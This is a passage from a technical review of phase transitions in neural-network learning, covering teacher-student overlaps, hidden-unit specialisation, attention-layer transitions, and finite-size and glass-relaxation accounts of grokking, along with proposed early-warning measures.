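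*Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reports the same kind of coexistence, between perfect generalisation and a metastable spin glass, for intermediate numbers of examples. Even without noise, finding the teacher is harder than knowing that only one student fits. The best-known message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates its estimates of all the weights, needs a load above the threshold. *Optimal Errors* leaves open whether any efficient algorithm can do better. The jump in $R$ therefore marks the point at which the data suffice to identify the teacher, but a training run may show a jump only at a higher load or not at all.

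### With continuous weights there is no jump

The transition disappears if the weights may take any value. The definition of $R$ and the formula for the error stay the same, but the entropy changes. For weights of fixed total length it becomes

$$s(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-R^2),$$

which falls without limit as $R$ approaches 1. There is always some room between the student and the teacher, and the most likely overlap moves into it gradually. The annealed estimate of the error is 0.155 at a load of 5, 0.089 at 10 and 0.047 at 20, so doubling the examples nearly halves the error. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found that the error of smooth networks in general follows an inverse power law at large loads. The replica calculation agrees that there is no jump here: *Optimal Errors* finds that the best achievable error falls smoothly for weights drawn from a bell curve and drops discontinuously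 for weights of ±1.

Continuous weights guarantee smooth learning only in the single perceptron. This limit matters because the weights of real networks are close to continuous. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied a large number of perceptrons that see the same input and vote on the answer. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the error drops discontinuously for both binary and continuous weights.

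### Hidden units that specialise

The perceptrons in a committee are hidden units, and a single $R$ cannot describe them because every student unit has an overlap with every teacher unit. Suppose the teacher and student each have two hidden units. Early on, each student unit might have an overlap of 0.5 with both teacher units. Later, one might have an overlap of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second, and the other the reverse. The average overlap is still 0.5, but the difference between each unit's two overlaps has grown from 0 to 0.8. Physicists call this change specialisation. It breaks the symmetry between the teacher's interchangeable units, and only chance decides which student unit comes to resemble which teacher unit. After specialisation, one can renumber the student's units to match the teacher's and compare their weights directly.

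Until recently the theory covered only networks with a few hidden units or very wide networks that barely adjust their hidden units. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. (*Physical Review X* published the work in July 2026, according to the Trieste newspaper Primorski dnevnik.) The number of weights in such a network is proportional to $d^2$, so they define the load as the number of examples divided by $d^2$. Most of their experiments with one hidden layer use 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, so a load of 1 means 40,000 examples, or two per weight.

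The student is ideal in that it takes all possible weights into account, in proportion to their probability given the examples, and is given the teacher's design and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. Below a critical load, the student's hidden units have no overlap with the teacher's. The student can still learn the part of the teacher's function that depends only on simple combinations of the inputs and of pairs of inputs, because fitting that part does not require finding any individual unit. Above the critical load, student units begin to align with teacher units and the error falls further. With tanh units, for which the pairwise part is absent, the error stays constant up to the transition and then drops suddenly.

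Units need not specialise together. The teacher multiplies each hidden unit's output by an outgoing weight before adding them up, and the units with the largest outgoing weights specialise first because they affect the answer most. Barbier and colleagues therefore use one overlap for each size of outgoing weight. When all the outgoing weights are equal there is one collective transition. With two sizes there are two transitions, and for tanh units the second, at a load of about 5, hardly shows in the error although the overlap of the weaker units rises clearly. With a continuous range of sizes, the theory predicts an endless sequence of transitions, and the error then looks much smoother than what is happening inside the network. Networks with two hidden layers add another kind of unevenness, as the layer nearer the input needs less data to specialise. (For three or more layers, the theory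 covers only a special type of unit, and all layers then specialise at the same load.)

Simulations tested these overlaps, but mostly with the student started at or near the teacher's weights. From a random start, and with outgoing weights of only a few sizes, the simulated student quickly reached the unspecialised state and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. For a continuous range of outgoing weights, the tests were inconclusive. The overlap therefore describes very well how closely an ideal student would match the teacher, but it is a poor guide to when a large network trained from scratch will reach that match.

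Some of the theory is also unproven. A rigorous result exists for units that square their input, but the equations for these units sometimes predict specialisation that cannot occur, at least in networks with fewer hidden units than inputs. Barbier and colleagues suspect numerical error, since the two free energies differ by at most about 1 per cent.

### When gradient descent finds the direction

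*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies how much data ordinary training needs. Its simplest target is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. The student is a single GeLU unit, a smooth version of the units that turn negative inputs into zero. It starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in steps, each computed from all the examples. The order parameter is the absolute value of the normalised overlap between the student's weights and the target's. The sign does not matter because flipping the sign of every target weight leaves the square unchanged.

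This symmetry makes the direction hard to find. At a random start the overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.014 for 5,000 inputs, and the average slope of the loss does not favour the target's direction over its opposite. Montanari and Wang prove that the overlap with such a direction stays negligible for any fixed number of steps as $d$ grows. After those steps the slope is small, and further progress depends on how the loss curves. If it curves downwards along the target's direction, a small overlap grows exponentially. At a growth rate of $\lambda$, the 35-fold increase from 0.014 to 0.5 takes a time of about $3.6/\lambda$.

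They calculate that this downward curve exists only above a critical number of examples per input, which is about 6.0 for the GeLU unit. Below that number, no direction of unusual curvature points towards the target, so curvature cannot guide the student there. They ran 60 trials at each of several sizes, from 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, and counted a trial as successful if the final overlap exceeded 0.5. The success rates matched the predicted threshold well. Just above the threshold, $\lambda$ is close to zero and learning is very slow, much as a magnet responds slowly near its critical temperature.

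The threshold of 6.0 depends on the training method as much as on the task. The best known algorithm for this target needs only 0.5 examples per input, and starting the same GeLU unit from that algorithm's estimate reduces the number of examples the unit needs about fivefold. Changing the loss, the type of unit or the step size would also change the threshold. The curvature calculation is rigorous, but the claim that the curvature governs the later course of training rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

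The same analysis helps explain specialisation. Suppose the target depends on two features and stays the same when they are exchanged. Gradient descent can learn the sum of the two features within a few steps, but their difference is a hard direction, which it learns only later, through the downward curvature. A student that has learned only the sum is like the unit with overlaps of 0.5 and 0.5.

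In a run with 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, well above the threshold, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The overlap then rose to 1 and the gap between the two losses closed. Montanari and Wang identify this as grokking. This is only a single run, but the overlap shows what the network found during the delay.

### Two overlaps in an attention layer

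Overlaps can also distinguish two ways of doing the same task. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) studies one attention layer, which replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the sequence. The weights can depend on where the tokens stand (positional attention) or on what they are (semantic attention). The teacher mixes the two. In the main example, which has two tokens, the positional part has a share of 0.3. It always puts 0.6 of its weight on the token being replaced and 0.4 on the other. The remaining 0.7 depends on the tokens' content.

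The student has $d$ weights, one for each value that represents a token. Cui and colleagues track the overlap $\theta$ between the student's weights and the teacher's semantic weights, and the overlap $m$ between the student's weights and the fixed pattern that the model adds to a token to mark its position. The loss has two minima, one with $m > 0$ and $\theta = 0$ and the other with $\theta > 0$ and $m = 0$. The positional minimum is lower when there are few examples per dimension, and the semantic minimum is lower beyond a critical number. Both overlaps jump at that number, so the global minimum undergoes a first-order transition. A larger positional share in the teacher generally raises the critical number, because the semantic part is then harder to detect.

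The two overlaps show whether the layer's attention is positional or semantic, which the error alone would not. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a simple linear model that can use only positions. The attention layer does worse than the linear model in its positional phase and overtakes it only at or after the switch to semantic attention. They also measured both overlaps at ten sizes from 10 to 500 dimensions, and the overlaps approached definite values as the size grew.

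These results describe the valleys but not how training ends up in one or the other. In the experiments with 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent started close to the valley being studied. For the semantic valley, it started at the teacher's own weights. From random starts, it sometimes reached one valley, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

### No teacher for a language model

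The binary perceptron's overlap does very well on most of the five tests. It separates the two regimes, the theory specifies which size should go to infinity, and no researcher picked it from thousands of candidates after seeing the result. It appears in the calculation because the number of students and their error both depend only on $R$. This also means that $R$ gives no advance warning in a perceptron, since $R$ and the test error determine each other and neither can change first. In networks with hidden units or attention, the overlaps contain information that the error does not, such as which units have specialised or which mechanism is in use. Overlaps are weakest on the fourth test, because changing the type of weight, the outgoing weights or the starting point can move a transition, split it or remove it.

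But calculating any of these overlaps requires the teacher's weights. Researchers have those weights because they made the teacher, and theorists can use such overlaps in small models of grokking for the same reason. When Barbier and colleagues tested their theory on photographs of handwritten digits, they used the digits only as inputs. People wrote the text that a language model learns from, so there are no teacher weights to compare with the model's own.

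The overlap between two students can sometimes substitute for the overlap between a student and the teacher. In the setting that Barbier and colleagues analyse, two students whose weights are drawn independently from the posterior distribution given the data have, on average, the same overlap with each other as either has with the teacher. This equality depends on the students reaching equilibrium and on their model assuming the teacher's actual design, weight distribution and level of label noise. Developers of language models don't know any of these properties for the source of their text, and their training runs stop long before equilibrium.

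## Grokking: the theory of a first-order transition and a finite-size test

Researchers who study grokking usually train networks on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7, because the count starts again after 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on a fixed share of them, and the rest form the test set. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn their circular order from the training examples.

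Power and colleagues described grokking on tasks of this kind in 2022. Test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then climbs to almost 100 per cent, and the length of the delay varies a lot. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 networks with different seeds at each of three training shares. They stopped a run once test accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent or more for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), or after 40,000 epochs. None of the networks generalised from 25 per cent of the pairs, 11 did from 30 per cent, and all 16 did from 40 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, the fastest run stopped at epoch 4,372 and the slowest at epoch 26,838. (Each share came with its own random selection of pairs, so Opus and Lu do not credit the share alone for the difference.)

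A network can answer the training questions by storing each answer separately, but this doesn't help with the test set. During the delay, a typical pair of Opus and Lu's networks gave the same answer to only 2.3 per cent of the test questions. The better solution is to place the numbers around a circle, with $n$ at the angle $2\pi k n/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums of 113 or more wrap around because whole turns leave the angle unchanged. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle. According to Bi and colleagues, earlier work suggests that grokking networks reorganise their diffuse internal activity into circular patterns of this kind.

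In grokking, therefore, test accuracy rises suddenly within a run, and the share of runs that generalise rises steeply as the training set grows. The theory and the experiment closest to the physics both concern the second change.

### One overlap for each hidden unit

The theory is the one by Rubin and colleagues, who train noisy networks until their weights settle into an equilibrium distribution. Their first model has a teacher that depends on a single direction $w^*$, of length 1, in a space of $d$ inputs:

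$$y = w^*\!\cdot x + \varepsilon\left[(w^*\!\cdot x)^3 - 3\,w^*\!\cdot x\right].$$

The first term is linear and the second is cubic, with $\varepsilon = -0.3$. For Gaussian inputs, the two terms are uncorrelated, so a student can learn one without the other. The student has $N$ hidden units and computes $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i\cdot x)$, where erf is an S-shaped function similar to tanh.

Rubin and colleagues reduce the description of the student from all $Nd$ incoming weights to one number per unit. They first replace the influence of the other units on any given unit with its average, as Weiss did for spins. This is exact for infinitely many hidden units with very small outgoing weights. Each unit then responds only to the average discrepancy, which is the part of the teacher's function that the whole network still gets wrong. Next, they assume there are enough examples to replace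 sums over examples with integrals. Up to the transition, the discrepancy is then $b$ times the linear term plus $c$ times the cubic term. A student that has learned nothing has $b = 1$ and $c = \varepsilon$, and a perfect student has $b = c = 0$.

What remains is the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ between one unit's incoming weights and the teacher's direction. Its probability is proportional to $e^{-S(\Phi)}$, where

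$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{d} = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{L}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{L}\right)^2, \qquad L = 1 + 2(\sigma_w^2 + \Phi^2).$$

Physicists call $S$ the action, and it plays the part of Landau's free energy. The first term comes from weight decay and pulls $\Phi$ towards zero. The second rewards a unit for reducing the discrepancy, and its strength depends on

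$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the smallest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of training examples | 3,000 |
| $d$ | Number of inputs | 150 |
| $N$ | Number of hidden units | 700 |
| $\sigma^2$ | Strength of the training noise | Varied, with the transition near 0.18 |
| $\sigma_a^2$ | Scale of the outgoing weights: without data, $a_i^2$ averages $\sigma_a^2/N$ | 8/700 |
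| $\sigma_w^2$ | Average squared length of a unit's incoming weights without data | 0.5 |

Doubling the number of examples or halving $\sigma^2$ quadruples $u$, while doubling the width halves it. In the thermodynamic limit of this model, $d$ goes to infinity and all the quantities grow in proportions that keep $u$ fixed.

When $u$ is small, the action has one minimum, at $\Phi = 0$. The student can still learn much of the linear part there, because the second term flattens the action around the minimum and the overlaps scatter more widely along the teacher's direction than along any other. Just before the transition, the variance of $\Phi$ is, by the formula, about six times what it would be without data.

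At $u \approx 30.2$, two further minima become as deep as the one at zero. With the values in the table, $b$ is then about 0.295 and $c$ is still close to −0.3. The action divided by $d$ is 0 at $\Phi = 0$, rises to 0.010 at 0.4, returns to 0 at 0.72 and reaches 0.048 at 1. (Rubin and colleagues place the new minima roughly at +1 and −1. The curve is quite flat in that region.) The new minima exist because a strongly aligned unit bends the S-shaped function, and the bend supplies some of the missing cubic term. A weakly aligned unit supplies almost none, so the minimum at zero cannot gradually turn into the other two. This is the Landau picture of a first-order transition, with $\Phi$ as the order parameter.

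The probability depends on $S$ itself, so the ridge matters more in larger systems. At $d = 150$, it makes values between the valleys about 4.5 times less likely than those in the valleys. At $d = 1{,}500$, the factor would be about three million.

### Units as droplets

Only some units jump to the new minima at first, because each unit that aligns with the teacher reduces the discrepancy. This weakens the second term of the action for all the others and raises the outer valleys again, so just enough units move to keep the valleys equally deep. Rubin and colleagues call this the mixed phase and compare the aligned units to droplets in a vapour. As $u$ increases further, the aligned fraction grows. Eventually the valley at zero becomes the shallower one and nearly all units are aligned.

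To test this, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes and collected the overlaps of all hidden units. The measured distribution approached the predicted one as size increased, both before and at the transition. The student began to learn the cubic part when $\sigma^2$ fell to about 0.18, and the change was sharper at larger sizes. Putting 0.18 into the formula for $u$ gives 30.2, so the predicted and observed thresholds agree very well.

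The transition also lets the network learn from fewer examples. An infinitely wide network that cannot adapt its hidden units treats all cubic functions of 150 inputs alike, and would need about 500,000 examples to learn this function. The student learned it from 3,000 because it first found the direction from the easy linear part and then reused that direction. Rubin and colleagues say that proving such a saving in general needs further work.

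They treat modular addition in a similar way, using hidden units that square their input. A unit's order parameter is the strength of one frequency in its incoming weights, so the ordered state is the circular solution. For 401 numbers and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins when $\sigma^2$ falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30 per cent between those values. They used an extra weight-decay term, chosen for convenience, to solve the equations, but a more natural term gave qualitatively similar results.

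### No training time in the theory

The theory predicts which state a network will settle into for a given $u$, not how the network changes during training. The number of examples, the noise and the width stay fixed during a training run, so $u$ does too. A delay would have to come from the time that units take to leave the valley at zero when other valleys are deeper, as in a vapour that fails to condense. Rubin and colleagues do not calculate that time.

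The theory also lacks the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues say that replacing the sums over examples with integrals "washes out" the gap, although they report finding it in experiments with finite data. The modular-addition version trains on every possible pair, so it has no test set and cannot predict that a network will need, say, 40 per cent of the pairs.

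The order parameter $\Phi$ distinguishes the two regimes well and is defined without reference to test accuracy. The theory also specifies $\Phi$ and how to scale the system before anyone runs an experiment. But researchers already know the direction of the artificial teacher in the cubic model and the right basis of frequencies in modular addition, so neither version shows what to measure in a network whose solution is unknown.

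### Scaling the task instead of the network

Bi and colleagues instead use an ordinary transformer, with no theory of its weights. Their control parameter is $f$, the share of all pairs used for training. They measure size by $p$, the number of hours on the clock, and use only prime values so that the numbers have no smaller repeating cycles inside them. Every run uses the same two-layer transformer with a width of 128 and a weight decay of 1.0, trained for up to 40,000 steps.

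They read the order parameter from the network's internal activity. For each of up to 7,600 pairs that belong to neither the training set nor the test set, the network produces a list of 128 numbers just before its answer. The covariance matrix of these lists records how the numbers vary together, and each of its eigenvalues is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Bi and colleagues sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and compute the head-tail contrast,

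$$m = \ln\frac{\text{sum of the five largest eigenvalues}}{\text{sum of all the others}}.$$

If all 128 directions varied equally, $m$ would be ln(5/123), or −3.2. It is 0 if the five largest account for half of the variation and 4.6 if they account for 99 per cent. The circular solution uses two directions per frequency, so a network that relies on a few frequencies should have a high $m$. The value is averaged over the last 1,000 or so steps of each run, so it describes the final state rather than a moment during training.

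The first set of runs covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training shares from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 networks in all. A second set concentrated on the steep region, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 shares from 0.36 to 0.46. As $p$ grew, the rise of $m$ with $f$ became steeper but stayed in about the same place. Bi and colleagues then used two tests from physics to check whether Binder curves for different sizes cross at a common point and whether the susceptibility peak keeps growing.

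| Measurement | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Training share at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Steady drift of the crossings with size | Not significant | Not significant |
| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The AIC (Akaike information criterion) scores a fitted curve by its squared error, with a penalty for each adjustable number. Bi and colleagues fitted the height of the susceptibility peak with two curves: a power of $p$, which grows without limit, and a constant times $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off. (This $b$ is unrelated to the one in the theory.) Both curves have two adjustable numbers, so the penalties cancel. With one peak per prime, the AIC difference of 11.4 in the first set means that the levelling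 curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's, and the difference of 16.8 in the second set means it was about 16 times. They conclude that the change behaves like a transition and that a smooth crossover is strongly disfavoured. Subtraction and multiplication led to the same conclusion on the first grid, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431.

### How much the crossings show

A magnet's Binder cumulant falls from 2/3 to 0 only because the magnetisation scatters around zero in the disordered phase. The head-tail contrast does not scatter around zero in either regime. If the contrast averages 1 in one regime and 4 in the other, with a scatter of 10 per cent in each, the cumulant is about 0.65 in both. The cumulant departs from that value only where the seeds disagree strongly, so its curve shows a dip rather than a step.

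A deep, narrow dip will usually cross a shallower, wider one on its flanks. Some crossings near the steep region are therefore expected whenever the change sharpens with $p$, and they add less to the evidence of the raw curves than they would for a magnet. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual end values do not apply, but argue that a common crossing is still meaningful if $m$ depends on $f$ and $p$ through a single combination, as it does near a continuous transition. They tried to confirm that dependence by making the curves coincide, but did not succeed. Their estimate of one exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared.

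They also had to choose among the crossings, and the figures in the table come from what they call the dominant branch. Another summary of the first set puts the addition crossing at 0.411. The move from 0.390 to 0.418 is larger than the whole spread in the second set, but it may only reflect gaps in the first grid, which has no training shares between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50.

### How much the growing peak shows

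The susceptibility here is the variance of $m$ across seeds multiplied by the number of seeds, not a measured response to a small perturbation. It peaks where some networks have grokked and others have not. If $m$ takes one of two values, its largest possible variance is a quarter of the squared difference between them. The peak can then grow with $p$ just because the two values move apart, which they can do because the contrast has no upper limit. All 50 seeds at a given $p$ and $f$ use the same training pairs, so the variance does not include the effect of which pairs were selected.

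The levelling curve represents only one kind of crossover, in which the peak rises most steeply at the smallest sizes and then flattens. The curve would also fit badly if the peak grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off at $p = 1{,}000$. Such a peak would look like a power law over the sizes tested, where the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest. Bi and colleagues describe their comparison as a test against a simple alternative, not against every possible crossover.

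Using $p$ as the system size differs from using the size of a magnet's lattice. A larger lattice has more spins that interact in the same way, whereas a larger $p$ gives the network more answers to tell apart with the same 128 dimensions. Bi and colleagues say that $p$ is not literally a length and that the network's capacity would become the bottleneck at much larger values. The limit of infinite $p$ therefore cannot be reached unless the width also grows, and they chose $p$ to avoid changing the width.

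The number of passes through the data also changes with $p$. At $f = 0.4$, the 40,000 steps are about 18,000 passes for $p = 53$ but only 325 for $p = 397$. A network that would have grokked at step 60,000 is counted as not grokking.

The result also depends on the number of eigenvalues in the head. Using three leads to the same conclusion as using five, but using ten weakens the separation at large sizes. Bi and colleagues compared several candidate measures before choosing the contrast, and they present that screening as validation, not as a search for the best crossings. The second set of runs kept the same definition, which gives some protection against a lucky choice. However, four of its six primes were already in the first set, so only 307 and 397 are new sizes.

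### First-order or continuous

The first set of runs suggested a continuous transition, since the Binder minimum extrapolated to about zero. In the second set, the two largest primes had negative minima and the extrapolated value was −0.67, which would normally indicate a first-order transition. The seeds should also fall into two groups at a first-order transition, but Bi and colleagues found a single group at every point they examined in the second set. They leave the order of the transition open.

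Very few unusual networks are enough to make the cumulant negative. If 49 of 50 seeds had $m = 1$ and the last had $m = 5$, the cumulant would be about −1.05. One of the checks for two groups requires a similar number of seeds on each side of a gap, so by design it would miss a small minority. A few outliers would therefore explain both the negative minima and the lack of detectable grouping.

Rubin and colleagues' theory suggests another reason for caution. In their mixed phase, the two states coexist among the hidden units of each network. Networks trained from different seeds would have similar fractions of aligned units, so they would form a single group even though the transition is first-order. Detecting this coexistence would require plotting the distribution over hidden units within one network, but Bi and colleagues plotted one value per network.

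### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A sharp boundary can also appear without any transition, because a slow process looks like a permanent state if it isn't observed for long enough. Glass is the standard example. A liquid that cools too quickly gets stuck in a disordered arrangement and then moves extremely slowly towards a more stable one. The temperature at which it appears to solidify depends on how fast it cools.

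Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, apply this idea to grokking by treating the weights as the positions of particles and the training loss as the energy. Memorisation then resembles rapid cooling into a glass, and generalisation resembles the slow relaxation that follows. They study the entropy, which measures how many sets of weights share a given loss. According to the summary in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they found that generalising weights fill a much larger volume than memorising ones, and that the number of accessible states does not collapse on the way from one to the other. The usual training algorithm still spends a long time among the rarer, memorising weights.

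If this is right, grokking is slow because training has to search for a path to the generalising solution, not because it has to wait for a rare fluctuation to carry the network over a ridge. *How to explain grokking* (2024) roughly estimates the delay using a related picture, in which noise moves the weights at random among solutions that all fit the training data. A random walk takes about $L^2$ steps to cover a distance that directed motion covers in $L$. If memorisation takes 1,000 steps and the path to generalisation is about as long, grokking should take about a million. Simulations show roughly those numbers, but the equal path lengths are an assumption.

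In a later conference abstract, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang and colleagues describe WanD, an optimiser that explores weights by a method from molecular simulation. WanD eliminates grokking and finds large-weight solutions that generalise. Zhang and colleagues present these results as counterexamples to the theory that grokking comes solely from a gradual change in the size of the weights.

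The absence of a bottleneck would be evidence against a first-order transition in which the whole network has to cross a ridge together. It would be weaker evidence against the theory of Rubin and colleagues, in which the hidden units cross one at a time and the ridge for each can be very low.

Bi and colleagues think that common crossings and a growing peak fit a transition better than a general slowdown. It is hard to be sure because they stopped at 40,000 steps, and the slowest networks would look the same in either case. Repeating the second set of runs with ten times as many steps would help distinguish the two. If the critical share stayed near 0.42, the boundary would be a property of the final state. If the share fell steadily with longer training, the boundary would look more like the apparent freezing point of a glass.

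Another test of the idea would measure the overlap between independently trained networks, a quantity physicists use to identify spin glasses. Zhang and colleagues analyze one network at a time, as Opus and Lu point out. Opus and Lu trained 16 networks per setting to compare in pairs, and published their analysis plan in advance. The comparison failed because their program matched hidden units incorrectly. It reordered each unit's weights but not its bias (a constant added to its input), so the reordered network no longer computed the same function. Their check used the same program both to scramble a network and to restore it, so it gave a perfect result despite the error. They report the result as undetermined. The spread of the overlaps was about 5.6 times larger after grokking than before, but the faulty matching could have produced that difference.

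### The order of the examples

In equilibrium, the final state of a network does not depend on the order in which it saw its examples. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, reports an experiment in which the order decides everything. The task is modular addition with $p = 9973$, and the training set contains 300,000 of the roughly 100 million pairs, or 0.3 per cent. Four transformers started from the same weights and trained on the same pairs, each with a different rule for ordering them:

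| Order of the examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reshuffled every epoch, the usual practice | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Shuffled once, then repeated | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
| Sorted by the remainder of the first number after dividing by 99, then repeated | 99.5% at epoch 487 |
| Sorted by the answer, then repeated | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

LeDoux explains this by the way one training step affects the next. Suppose the network trains on batch A and then on batch B. The first step moves the weights, so the slope that the network sees for B differs from the slope it would have seen before:

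$$\nabla L_B(\theta') \approx \nabla L_B(\theta) - \eta\, H_B(\theta)\, \nabla L_A(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the first step, $\eta$ is the step size, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses on the two batches, and $H_B$ describes how the loss on B curves. The last term depends on which batch came first. If the order changes every epoch, these terms point in varying directions and largely cancel, so over 100 epochs they add up to about 10 times the effect of a single term. If the order repeats, they can add up to 100 times that effect.

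The network's internal structure supports the explanation. Sorting the examples by their remainder on division by 99 gives the sequence a repeating pattern with a frequency of about 101 (9973/99). By epoch 3, frequency 101 was the strongest in the network's representation of the numbers, and it was the strongest for all six seeds that LeDoux tried. The individual examples do not contain this frequency. Five of the six seeds later generalised, as did all six with a fixed random order.

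LeDoux also claims that a fixed order removes the delay of grokking, but the accuracy curves do not fully support this. In the sorted run, training accuracy reached 90 per cent by about epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5 per cent until about epoch 200. LeDoux argues that the network was building the circular solution throughout but still had too few frequencies to answer unseen questions. There is still a delay, though on this account it would be a different sort from one spent replacing memorised answers, and much shorter.

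The comparison with reshuffling rests on one seed, and the large difference appears only with very little data. At $p = 97$, with 26.5 per cent of the pairs, reshuffled networks also generalise, and a fixed order reduces the number of epochs needed by 9 to 32 per cent, depending on the weight decay. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable task, because almost any repeated order of numbers on a circle contains some useful frequencies. LeDoux is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint.

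Even so, if a network can learn modular addition from 0.3 per cent of the pairs, the critical share of about 0.4 must depend on the training method as well as the task. With ordinary training, the share seems stable over the sizes that Bi and colleagues tested. LeDoux cites a proof that some networks can learn the task from a number of examples that grows roughly as $p^{5/3}$. Since the number of pairs grows as $p^2$, the critical share would then fall as $p^{-1/3}$, from 0.42 at $p = 149$ to about 0.30 at $p = 397$. The crossings in the second set of runs show no such drift.

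The head-tail contrast might not work for LeDoux's networks. By the end of training, the sorted run represented the numbers with 40 strong frequencies. If the activity just before the answer has about as many, the five largest eigenvalues would cover only two or three of them, and the contrast could stay low even in a network that answers 99.5 per cent of the test questions correctly.

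## Measures that move before test accuracy in grokking

During the long plateau before grokking, neither training nor test accuracy shows whether the network is about to generalise or never will, so researchers have looked for quantities inside the network that change earlier.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) defined two such measures in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition and found that it used the circular solution with a handful of frequencies. They then split the network's output into the part that comes from those frequencies and the rest. Restricted loss keeps only the frequencies, so it measures how well the circular solution would do on its own. Excluded loss removes them and is computed on the training examples, so it measures how well the network could still do from memory. During the plateau,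 restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises, while the ordinary losses hardly change. The network is building the circular solution throughout, but memorised answers still spoil its output on new pairs until weight decay has removed most of them.

Computing either loss requires the frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the fully trained network. Neither loss can be defined for a task whose solution nobody has worked out. Several researchers proposed more general measures in 2026.

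### Four measures that need no known solution

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, start from the same eigenvalues as Bi and colleagues' head-tail contrast. If $p_k$ is the share of the total variation along the $k$-th of $d$ directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \ln p_k .$$

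The normalized entropy is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when only one varies. For example, if four directions account for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the variation, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280, and dividing by ln 4 gives 0.92. More concentrated shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.42. Truong and colleagues' transformers have 128 directions. Their normalized entropy started at about 0.78, equivalent to equal variation along 44 directions, and averaged 0.609 at grokking, equivalent to about 19.

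The commutator defect measures the curvature of the loss instead. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, goes back to the starting weights, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the steps:

$$\mathcal D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

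Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients (the slopes of the loss) on the two batches. If each gradient is the same everywhere, the order of the batches makes no difference and the defect is zero. Curvature makes the defect positive, through the same effect LeDoux used to explain why the order of examples matters. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

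Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at whether examples with the same answer sit close together in the network's activity. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between the centres of two classes}}{\text{mean squared distance of an example from the centre of its class}}.$$

Suppose the activity is a single number. If one class has examples at 0 and 2 and the other at 1 and 3, the centres are 1 apart and each example is 1 from its centre, so the ratio is 1. If the second class were at 4 and 6 instead, the centres would be 4 apart and the ratio would be 16, because it uses squared distances. Golwala computes the ratio on test examples and sets the alarm threshold at 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

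The effective dimension of gradients borrows from models of earthquakes. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, places the components of the gradient, one for each weight, on the nodes of a random graph. Any node whose value is in the top tenth passes 30 per cent of it to its neighbours. That may push them over the same limit, and the process continues for up to 20 rounds. The number of transfers is the size of the avalanche. Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of weights $N$ and fits the largest avalanche in each epoch as

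$$s_{\max}\propto N^{D}.$$

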